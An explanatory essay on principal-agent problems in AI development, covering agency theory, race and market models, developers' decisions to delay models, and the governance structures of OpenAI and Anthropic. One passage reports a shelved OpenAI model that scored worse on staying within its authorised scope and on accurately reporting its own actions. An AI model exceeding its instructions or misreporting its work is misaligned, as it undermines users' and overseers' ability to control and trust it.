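# Principal-agent problems in AI development: how the incentives of developers, regulators and the public diverge from safety

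## Principals, agents and the chain of delegation in AI

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf, and the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. Adam Smith described the problem in 1776, when he wrote that nobody should expect the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, to watch over it as anxiously as partners do their own. Economists turned the idea into a formal theory in the 1970s, mostly to explain pay, insurance and the relation between shareholders and managers.

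A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), decide how carefully to test a model and when to release it. Almost no one outside these companies can observe how they do this. The public relies on legislators to set rules, legislators rely on regulators to apply them, and regulators rely heavily on what the companies report. Anyone designing or evaluating oversight of these companies faces the questions that owners have long faced with managers: where the two sides' interests diverge, what an outsider can measure, who should check, and who should pay for the checking.

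When someone sells a house through an estate agent, economists call the seller the principal and the estate agent, who decides how hard to push for a better price, the agent. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, separated two advantages that an agent can have. The first is hidden action. For example, a patient cannot check whether the doctor is being as diligent as possible. The second is hidden information. A buyer of life insurance often knows more than the insurer about the chance of dying young, and if everyone pays the same premium, people at high risk buy more cover and people at low risk buy less. Insurers call the first moral hazard and the second adverse selection.

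In AI, how thoroughly a developer's staff tested a model is a hidden action, and the test results are hidden information. The distinction matters because inspection alone does not solve the problem of hidden information. A regulator can see that a company has released a model without knowing whether the company had reason to withhold it.

### Agency cost

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and give that person some authority to make decisions. They defined agency cost as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to limit the agent's departures from the principal's interest, including through budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding costs are what the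 agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to ensure that the principal is compensated for bad conduct. Residual loss is the money value of the divergence that remains after both.

In the case of a frontier developer, a regulator's spending on inspectors is a monitoring cost. Bonding includes writing and following a safety framework (a published document saying which risks the company tests for and what it will do at set thresholds), or buying insurance to compensate people the company might injure. The residual loss is the harm from shortcuts that nobody caught or deterred.

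The best arrangement will usually leave some residual loss, because an extra inspection that costs more than the harm it prevents raises total agency cost. That loss is easier to accept when the risk is a late delivery than when it is a catastrophe, because the residual loss from a catastrophe could far exceed the costs of monitoring and bonding, and a mistaken estimate of it would make the total wrong as well.

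### The contract problem

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, set out the basic problem in a few lines. The agent chooses an effort *e*, which the principal cannot see. Effort and luck together produce an outcome *x*, which both can see. Before the agent acts, the principal commits to a reward *s(x)* that depends only on the outcome. The agent gets satisfaction *u(s(x))* from the reward and bears a cost *c(e)* from the effort, while the principal keeps *x − s(x)*. The principal looks for the reward scheme and the effort level that

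maximise E[*x − s(x)* | *e*]

subject to

*A(e)* ≥ *A(e′)* for every other effort *e′*, and

*A(e)* ≥ *U*.

Here E[… | *e*] means the average over luck when effort is *e*. The agent's net payoff, *A(e)* = E[*u(s(x))* | *e*] − *c(e)*, is the average satisfaction from the reward minus the burden of the effort. *U* is the payoff the agent could get elsewhere. The first condition makes the agent willing to take care, because no other effort level would leave the agent better off. The second makes the agent willing to take part.

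For AI, *e* can stand for the care taken in testing and securing a model, and *s* for everything that depends on the outcome, such as revenue, fines and reputation. The participation condition is easy to forget in policy debates. A developer that finds one country's terms too harsh may move the project to another, leaving the first country's regulator with nothing to oversee.

A principal who can see an agent's effort can pay a flat sum for the right effort and nothing for less. If she can't, she can pay by results instead, but this is costly when luck also affects them. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the example of a machine repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks. If the owner can watch him, the best contract pays a flat ¼ and he puts in an effort of 1. If she sees only the running time *x*, the best contract pays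 (*x*/2 + ¼)², which is 1/16 if the machine fails at once and much more if it runs for a long time. His effort falls to ½, his average pay rises to 5/16, and the weighted sum of the two parties' welfare falls from ¾ to 9/16. This loss occurs even though neither party cheats, because the repairman dislikes risk and his pay now depends partly on luck.

A simpler version shows what governs the size of the problem. Suppose the reward is a fixed sum plus a share α of the outcome, and the outcome is effort plus random noise with variance σ². The best share is then

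α* = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c″*),

where *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk and *c″* how steeply the cost of extra effort climbs. With no noise the best share is 1, and the agent bears the full consequences. When *r*σ²*c″* equals 1 the best share is a half, and when it equals 3 the best share is a quarter. The reason is that the agent's burden from risk, ½*r*α²σ², grows with the square of the stake. Doubling the stake quadruples the burden, and the principal has to make up for it or the agent will walk away.

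Safety outcomes are a very noisy measure of how careful a developer is. A developer that skimps on testing will usually get through the year without a disaster, and a careful one may be unlucky. Still, how far the formula should restrain anyone setting penalties depends on who bears them. It applies most strongly to individuals, such as an executive whose bonus depends on a safety record. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they have less to fear from any one fine. Arrow pointed out that the difficulty disappears if the agent does not mind risk at all, because the agent can pay the principal a fixed amount and keep the rest, like a tenant farmer who pays a fixed rent. But he added that this solution fails once the risks are large compared with the agent's wealth. The losses from a serious AI accident could easily be that large, even for a rich company.

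Repetition would also help. Arrow described a result by the economist Roy Radner, in which the principal adds up outcomes over many rounds and imposes a severe penalty only if the total falls below a set level. A shirking agent is then certain to fall below it eventually, while an honest one very rarely will. This could work for frequent, minor failures of AI products, but it offers little for catastrophes, because collecting the data would mean letting them happen, which no regulator wants.

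### The chain of delegation

A chain of several principal-agent relationships connects the public to the engineers who build a model, and most of the agents in it are also principals to someone else.

| Principal | Agent | Hidden action | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Legislators | How much work goes into AI bills and hearings | What companies and officials have told them in private |
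| Legislators | Regulator | How thoroughly its staff inspect | How well its staff understand the models |
| Regulator | Frontier developer | How much care goes into testing and security | What internal tests and near-misses have shown |
| Investors | Board | How hard directors question executives | What directors know about the company's risks |
| Board | Executives | How they trade safety work against release dates | Which warnings have reached them |
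| Executives | Staff | How carefully they run each test | Which flaws they suspect but have not written up |
| Whoever commissions the review | Outside evaluator | How hard its testers look for faults | What they found and left out |

Agency costs accumulate along the chain of delegation. Jensen and Meckling observed that a top manager has to work through people such as divisional vice-presidents and cannot fully control them, so some resources go to their purposes instead. They said government bureaus have the same problem. The public is furthest from the testing it cares about, and a failure at one link can make the others ineffective. A strict statute achieves little if the regulator's staff cannot tell a good test from a poor one, or if they come to serve the industry they oversee (regulatory capture).

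Information has to pass up the same chain, and the people who supply it generally know how it will be used. Holmström learned this in his first job, when the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom sent him to its factories to collect data for a model that would guide investment. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get them the money. After some months, he advised the company to drop the project. A regulator that ties restrictions to the results of a developer's own tests faces much the same problem.

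Investors enter the chain through the board, which acts for them in an ordinary company. Users are principals of the developer in a fairly strict sense, because they have a contract with it. Jensen and Meckling noted that a sale usually leaves a continuing contract, under which a disappointed buyer can seek a remedy. But users pay for a product that works for them, and they have no special reason to pay for the safety of bystanders.

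Outside evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test its models or review its safety practices, are harder to place in the chain of delegation. The public would like them to monitor the developer on its behalf, but if the developer hires them, the developer is their principal. Agency theory gives a reason to want evaluators. Holmstrom proved in 1979 that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both principal and agent better off. However, his proof takes the information as given, whereas an evaluator has interests and chooses how much effort to make, so adding one also adds an agency relationship.

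"The developer" is a convenient shorthand. Jensen and Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction formed by contracts among many people with conflicting aims. They argued that it behaves more like a market, and objected to treating it as a person with motives. On this view, the way to predict whether a company will delay a risky release is to ask who inside can stop it and what happens to that person afterwards, rather than what the company wants.

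### One agent, several principals

A frontier developer answers to investors, customers and usually more than one government. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses this situation. Sometimes several parties choose to delegate a decision to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through a shared broker. An evaluator that tests models for competing developers is in the broker's position. In other cases, the agent already has the power to decide, and several parties try to influence it. The paper's example is several levels of government that tax the same firm and also try to reduce its pollution. An AI company subject to state, national and foreign rules is in a similar position.

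In their model, each principal announces a reward scheme separately, and the agent responds to the combined scheme. All the principals see the outcome, but none sees the agent's action. The combined scheme brings about the resulting action at the lowest possible cost, because each principal can in effect cancel the others' offers and substitute the total it prefers. But that action may not be the best one for the principals as a group. If they could reach the ideal outcome by cooperating fully, they can also reach it while acting separately. Where hidden action would cause losses even under full cooperation, acting separately generally adds to those losses. AI oversight probably falls in this second case, because care in AI development is hard to observe.

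The principals' rewards may offset one another. If investors reward early release and a regulator rewards thorough testing, each reward draws effort away from what the other side wants. *Incentives in Common Agency*, a theoretical paper, describes diverging principals as a recognised obstacle to strong incentives and proposes that principals make their monitoring contingent, which can lead the agent to see the tasks as complementary. This result requires the agent's risk aversion to fall fast enough as the agent grows richer, and it is hard to see how a regulator would establish that about a company.

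Principals who agree can also do badly. If two regulators both want safe models, each saves money when the other pays for the audit, and the developer may end up with less scrutiny than either would have given it alone. Two agencies can also waste the developer's effort by demanding the same tests in different formats. The natural remedy is for the principals to act as one. Bernheim and Whinston thought that shareholders who disagree can still count as a single principal, because a company's procedures produce one collective decision on managers' pay. Governments have no such procedure for AI developers unless they agree to create one, and Bernheim and Whinston called the poor coordination among American state and federal agencies "notorious".

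### Where the theory fits loosely

Arrow acknowledged that the theory tends to recommend complicated payment schedules that hardly anyone uses. Doctors' fees, for example, do not depend on whether the patient recovers, though the doctor-patient relation is an almost perfect example of hidden action. He attributed this partly to the difficulty of writing, understanding and verifying elaborate contracts, and partly to the fact that superiors judge people on criteria they could not have stated in advance. He also stressed non-monetary rewards, such as professional ethics and reputation. An engineer at an AI company may test carefully to keep colleagues' respect, and an oversight scheme based only on bonuses and fines will leave out that motive.

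The standard model also assumes that principal and agent agree on how likely each outcome is at each level of effort. But developers, regulators and the public hold very different views of how dangerous AI models are, and the developers themselves may not know. *An economic model for AI governance*, a blog essay that models the public, a company's managers and the AI system together, starts from shared beliefs but acknowledges that this assumption is untrue in some important cases. Researchers also apply principal-agent theory to AI systems as agents, but the agents of concern here are people and institutions.

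Jensen and Meckling's definition of an agency relationship requires a contract, and the largest misfit with AI is that the public never signed one with any developer. Arrow used the terms more broadly, treating a careless driver as the agent of the person he hits and a polluter as the agent of society, though he admitted that this "may seem an odd use of language". Part of the problem is therefore external harm, which falls on people other than the company that caused it. In an agency problem, a principal who could see everything would pay for the right action. With external harm, a factory's neighbours can see the smoke but have nothing to enforce until a regulation or a court gives them a claim.

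Ordinary market pressure is also weaker here. Investors who cannot check a company's books will pay less for its shares, which gives managers a reason to publish accounts and hire auditors voluntarily. People put at risk by a model they never bought have no share or purchase price they can lower in response. Giving shareholders better control over executives may not help these people either. Executives who serve their shareholders perfectly may still take a gamble that benefits shareholders at the risk of harming outsiders, including one that a less obedient executive would have refused.

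## Working out where a developer's interests part from the public's

A little algebra shows how far a developer that serves its shareholders well can fall short of what the public wants. Let *s* now stand for the developer's spending on safety and *p(s)* for the chance of an accident. More spending lowers that chance, though each extra dollar lowers it by less. An accident costs the developer *a*, and it costs everyone together, the developer included, *H*. A developer that counts only its own money chooses the spending that minimises

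*s* + *p(s)*·*a*,

whereas the public wants it to minimise

*s* + *p(s)*·*H*.

The developer stops spending on safety once another dollar would save it only a dollar of expected loss, which happens where −*p′(s)*·*a* = 1. At that point, another dollar would still save society as a whole *H/a* dollars. The developer's loss, *a*, is smaller than the total harm, *H*, because much of the harm falls on others and a court cannot collect more than the company owns. The developer therefore stops too early, even if it is neither reckless nor misinformed.

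### An invented example

In this invented example, a firm could spend $1bn on extra testing to cut the chance of a $200bn accident from 2% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $4bn to $1bn, so the public would gain $3bn. But the firm has only $40bn to lose, so its own expected loss would fall from $0.8bn to $0.2bn. That $0.6bn gain is less than the cost of the test, so the firm skips it. The firm would need about $67bn at stake for the test to pay for itself.

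Optimism widens the gap. If the firm's managers thought the test would remove one percentage point of risk instead of one and a half, they would need $100bn at stake to justify running it. But the gap would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

Firms can usually choose how much to test, not just whether to. Suppose that each $1bn of testing cut the risk to a quarter of its previous level, and that the firm could spend any amount. It would spend about $75m and leave the risk at 1.8%. The public would want it to spend about $1.24bn and bring the risk down to 0.36%. With this kind of testing, a firm that bears a fifth of the harm leaves five times as much risk as the public would want.

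One objection is that the calculation ignores what people lose while they wait for a better model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, including cures for diseases. This is a fair point, but the test is still worth running from the public's point of view unless the wait costs users more than $2bn. A delay also costs the firm revenue, which gives it another reason to skip the test.

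### Adding a rival

Now suppose there are two firms, and that each would lose $100bn if its own model caused an accident. Either firm on its own would run the test, because spending $1bn would save it $1.5bn. But suppose also that a firm that skips the test reaches the market sooner and takes $2bn from a rival that waits. Each firm's expected costs are then:

| | Rival waits to test | Rival skips the test |
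|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits to test** | $1.5bn | $3.5bn |
| **Firm skips the test** | $0 | $2bn |

Skipping is $1.5bn cheaper for each firm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip and bear costs of $2bn each, although they would have borne only $1.5bn each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The prize here is $2bn, but any prize above $0.5bn would produce the same dilemma.

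Making each firm pay for all the harm it causes would not reliably solve this. A firm with the full $200bn at stake would be exactly indifferent between waiting and skipping, because it would still count the $2bn as a gain, even though that gain comes at its rival's expense and the public gets nothing from it. A regulator therefore has two conflicts of interest to address, one between the firm and the people it might harm, and one between the firm and its rivals.

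Firms in this position have good reason to ask for a rule that binds them all while refusing to stop alone, and the leading developers behave roughly this way. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, but Anthropic itself has committed to only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) linked the difference to investor pressure to keep pace. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

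Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay from before the European Union finished its AI Act, argues less generously that the largest companies call for regulation at least partly in the hope that friendly rules will entrench them and raise their competitors' costs. A company caught in a dilemma and one seeking protection from competition can make the same public statements, so the details of a rule it proposes are better evidence of its motives than its call for regulation. A 60-day wait would at least burden Anthropic more than its current practice does.

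### Racing to be first

In the two-firm example, the loser of the race forfeits some business. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), modelled a harsher contest in which the first team to build a transformative AI wins everything. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its speed is its capability minus that level. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

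Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If it were any more careful, the other team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. When the teams are equally capable, safety falls to zero. A lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster.

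Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger. More surprisingly, they found that the risk also grows as teams know more about capabilities, both their own and their rivals'. For example, suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both know all capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages only one third.

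This complicates oversight, because the public needs some of the same information. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Legislators could use that finding, but so could Anthropic's competitors. Information about a rival's precautions is different from information about its progress, however. If two firms could verify each other's tests, they could agree to wait and would notice if either broke the agreement. The model's result concerns capabilities, so it isn't an argument against that kind of openness.

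The model simplifies heavily by assuming a single race with one finish, in which each team sets its safety level once. Companies that release a new AI model every few months are closer to the two-firm example, at least until one of them expects a lead that the others could never make up.

### Suppliers and the businesses that build on them

Competition can also encourage safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one supplier of a language model and several competing businesses that build products on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model covers everyday errors like this and excludes catastrophic risks.

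The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each business. The businesses decide how much safety training to add, then compete for customers. Accidents add *b*/*N*^β to a business's cost per unit, where *b* measures how costly they are and β measures how quickly training reduces them. *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ combines the business's own safety data, *k*, with the supplier's, *n*. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the supplier's general data suits each business less well than its own. In the main version, only the businesses pay for accidents, through fines and lost reputation. The supplier cares about safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

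Tsoy found that the businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer product lowers a business's costs and lets it take sales from its competitors, but the industry gains little from sales that change hands. In the two-firm example, a firm took sales from its rival by skipping the test. The cases differ because safety slows a firm down in that example, but makes its product cheaper to run in Tsoy's.

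The comparison changes if the benchmark is market welfare, which adds consumers' benefits to the industry's profits. By that standard, the businesses overinvest only if γ²(*m* − 1) + γ exceeds 2, where *m* is the number of businesses and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. Two businesses can never meet this condition, so they invest too little. If γ is 0.5, meeting it requires at least eight businesses. More competition doesn't always mean more safety, because it also cuts the profits that a safer product would protect.

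The supplier may underinvest by either benchmark. Its safety work benefits every business, but it recovers only part of that value in its fees. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, it has the same bargaining power as each business, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the businesses still add training of their own, the supplier will invest only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

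Tsoy then considered what a regulator could do:

| Intervention | Effect on total safety investment | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the businesses' products | Rises if the standard is stricter than current practice | Businesses may stop using the model |
| Minimum standard for the supplier's model | Rises only if the supplier's work exceeds what businesses would reach alone; otherwise they cut back to match | The supplier may leave the market |
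| Higher fines for accidents | Rises, if safety training can prevent most of them | Lower profits, so slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Rises, if paid to whichever side is still adding to the total | Public money |
| Moving existing liability from businesses to the supplier | No change | The supplier passes the cost on in its fees |

Even when a standard for the supplier leaves total safety unchanged, it can save money because one company does work that many would otherwise repeat. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one supplier and one business, weak regulation could reduce safety investment. Tsoy did not find this, and attributed the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its omission of competition and bargaining. Theorists disagree on whether a weak rule is worse than none, and the answer seems to depend on modelling choices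 that nobody has checked against data.

The results also depend on perfect enforcement, which leaves out the hidden action that makes oversight hard. Market welfare also excludes the harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy added this harm in an appendix, the best level of investment could go up or down, because safer products also sell more, and more use means more accidents. The model is most useful for explaining the harms that markets handle fairly well, which are frequent mistakes that cost a paying customer money and that the customer can trace to the product.

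### Reputation, customers and recruits

A good reputation can narrow the gap in two ways. If customers would leave a firm after an accident, the firm has more to lose, so *a* is larger. If they prefer a careful firm even when nothing goes wrong, safety work earns back part of its cost. The single firm in the invented example would run the test if it brought in just over $0.4bn of extra business.

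Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described how this works in recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down that this was why. He wrote that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them. He sometimes saw a similar effect with customers and the media, and called the process a "Race to the Top".

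This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. But the account comes from an executive whose company's strategy depends on it being true, and it leaves out which practices spread and what they cost. Amodei also conceded that commercial competition drives a real race to the bottom. He added that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it is in the lead, though its lead also speeds up the whole field.

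Customers are better at rewarding reliability than safety. A business that buys a coding assistant will soon notice if it deletes files, and can switch to another. It can't easily tell that the assistant would also help a stranger design a weapon. Reputation probably helps most with the kinds of failure in Tsoy's model and least with rare disasters, for which a firm has no track record.

Still, companies have some incentives to hold back from deploying ever more powerful models with few guardrails, and two of them did hold back in the autumn of 2026. Just Security's claim that they have "every incentive" to deploy such models is therefore too strong.

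### When developers hold back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been expected to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

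Shelving a finished model is costly, since the company has already paid to train it. But a firm that cared only about its own losses might have made the same decision, because both failings, exceeding instructions and misreporting work, would also bother paying customers.

Anthropic's decision came two months later. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining a new model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Armstrong and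 colleagues' model, such narrow leads are the dangerous case.

The delay may have cost Anthropic a good deal without slowing AI much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported a median estimate that it set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimate came from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thought it slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

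The 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research has a larger effect in these forecasts. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the expected delays were about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) sharply criticised Anthropic's offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likened the offer to slowing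 from 90 km/h to 85.

These forecasts measure the time gained but not what a company does with it. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. If those figures are accurate, the staff transfers may matter more than the six weeks, because they continue after January.

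A firm's motives are harder to infer. Suppose outsiders learned that the invented firm, which they believe has $40bn to lose, had run the $1bn test at an apparent net cost to itself of $0.4bn. That decision would be equally consistent with two explanations. The firm might care about the other $160bn of harm, in which case it must count that harm at one sixth of its full value or more. Or it might have more to lose than outsiders think, at least $67bn instead of $40bn.

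Anthropic's case is similarly ambiguous. Nolan reported that its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which hardly suggests that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially amid rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company also faced growing criticism from safety researchers, which gave it a reason to repair its reputation. And outsiders cannot easily check that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably blow the whistle.

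A company's failure to hold back is also a poor guide to its motives. A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a company might reasonably keep going if it put the chance of a good outcome at 80% in its own hands and 60% in a rival's. A company could sincerely believe this, but the belief would also be convenient for one that simply wanted to win. In the race model, the belief would have much the same effect as enmity, since a team that dreads a rival's victory will accept more risk to prevent it.

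Past restraint is also a poor guide to what a company will do when more is at stake. Another commenter, Afterimage, did not expect Anthropic to fake a pause now, because it would lose trust for very little gain, but was less sure about the last few months before superintelligence. In the two-firm example, a firm that valued its reputation at $2bn would wait, since skipping the test gains it only $1.5bn. If the prize for skipping rose from $2bn to $20bn, the same firm would skip the test.

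## Shaping decisions inside the company: boards, investors and staff

Inside the invented firm, particular people would make the decision to skip the $1bn test. A product team would propose a release date, executives would approve it, and the board could overrule them if it heard in time. People at each level know less about the model than those below them, and have different reasons to care whether the model is safe.

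Directors depend on what executives choose to tell them. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. When a company has a public mission, the people the mission is meant to benefit are also principals, and they see the least of what happens inside the company.

Companies often give staff shares to bring their interests into line with the owners'. In the invented example, this would give staff the owners' financial incentive to skip the test. Suppose an employee holds 0.01% of the firm, a stake worth $4m if the firm is worth the $40bn it could lose. Through those shares, the test would cost the employee $100,000 and save $60,000 of expected loss, so skipping it would leave the employee $40,000 better off. A director who owned no shares and counted everyone's losses would run the test, because it is worth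 a net $2bn to the public. Conscience may still lead the employee to support the test despite the financial incentive to skip it.

### Who acts for the mission

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a form of company whose directors may weigh other interests against profit. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's directors can balance stockholders' financial interests with those of people the company materially affects and with its charter's mission to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law does little to compel directors to use this freedom to show restraint. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding, and not the people a model might injure, can sue directors for neglecting this balance.

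Both companies have therefore given another body the power to choose directors on the mission's behalf. At OpenAI, that body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%, while other investors and staff held the rest. New share issues dilute such stakes, but the foundation's control comes from a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors. At Anthropic, the body is a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described it as an independent body of five trustees, who hold special Class T shares that let them elect and remove some directors, with the number increasing in stages.

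| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian of the mission | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees |
| Guardian's financial stake | About 26% in October 2025 | None intended for the trustees |
| Power over the board | Appoints and removes all directors | Elects and removes some directors, rising to a majority |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | Works through the directors it elects |
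| Outside check on the guardian | State attorneys general, who supervise charities | A large enough majority of stockholders |

A guardian's financial stake also creates a conflict of interest. The foundation's charitable budget depends on OpenAI's value, so costly delays shrink that budget. A foundation with 26% of the hypothetical firm would lose about $0.1bn by insisting on the test. Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict by giving its trustees no financial interest in the company. But such trustees also have little to lose financially if they are inattentive, so the arrangement relies on the non-monetary rewards that Arrow stressed, such as reputation and professional ethics.

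Overlapping membership also limits the foundation's independence. At the reorganisation, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The committee can stop a model's release under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted the reorganisation. This power may prove more useful than the right to dismiss directors, because the committee can use it without throwing the company into turmoil.

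The main criticism of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is that it may have little power in a conflict with stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had said that changing the Trust without the trustees' consent would require a large majority of stockholders, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust's powers grew. It also called the Trust an experiment, which is a reasonable argument for keeping some way to correct it. Still, if stockholders can vote the Trust away, they have the most reason to do so when its restraint would cost them the most money.

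Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 could strengthen or weaken its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Thousands of small stockholders are harder to organise against the trustees than a few venture capital funds are, though a handful of large investors may still hold enough votes. But directors can now see in the daily share price how investors react to their caution, and staff can see how that caution affects their savings. Judging the Trust today requires checking the listed company's charter for how large a majority could override it and whose shares count towards that majority.

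### OpenAI's board crisis

In 2023, OpenAI's board had much of the power that someone designing safeguards for a company's mission would want. It was the nonprofit's board, it controlled the company, and investors had no vote on it. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he was back within five days.

OpenAI's staff did the most to reverse the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because OpenAI paid staff partly in rights to a share of its future profits. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy some of these rights at a price that valued the company at about $86bn, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

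Three OpenAI directors whom Fortune (2024) described as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company the following year, told the magazine that he had already been worried about its culture. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish.

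The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had formal authority but little real authority. It could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run a company whose staff and main supplier of computing power were about to leave. Although the charter gave investors no vote, Microsoft could protect its interests by offering the staff jobs.

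It is less clear that the staff chose money over safety. The board gave them almost no explanation, many of them admired Altman, and it is uncomfortable to refuse to sign a letter that nearly every colleague has signed. A few did refuse, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded that it arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore good evidence of who held power at OpenAI, but not of what the staff would have done if the directors had shown them a dangerous test result.

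### Do mission-driven companies drift?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way a company with ethical owners can end up acting as if its owners had no ethical concerns. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because the bidder plans to drop one of its costly ethical practices. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, since one person's shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds. An OpenAI employee with doubts about the letter of November 2023 was in a similar position, because one missing signature would not have changed the outcome.

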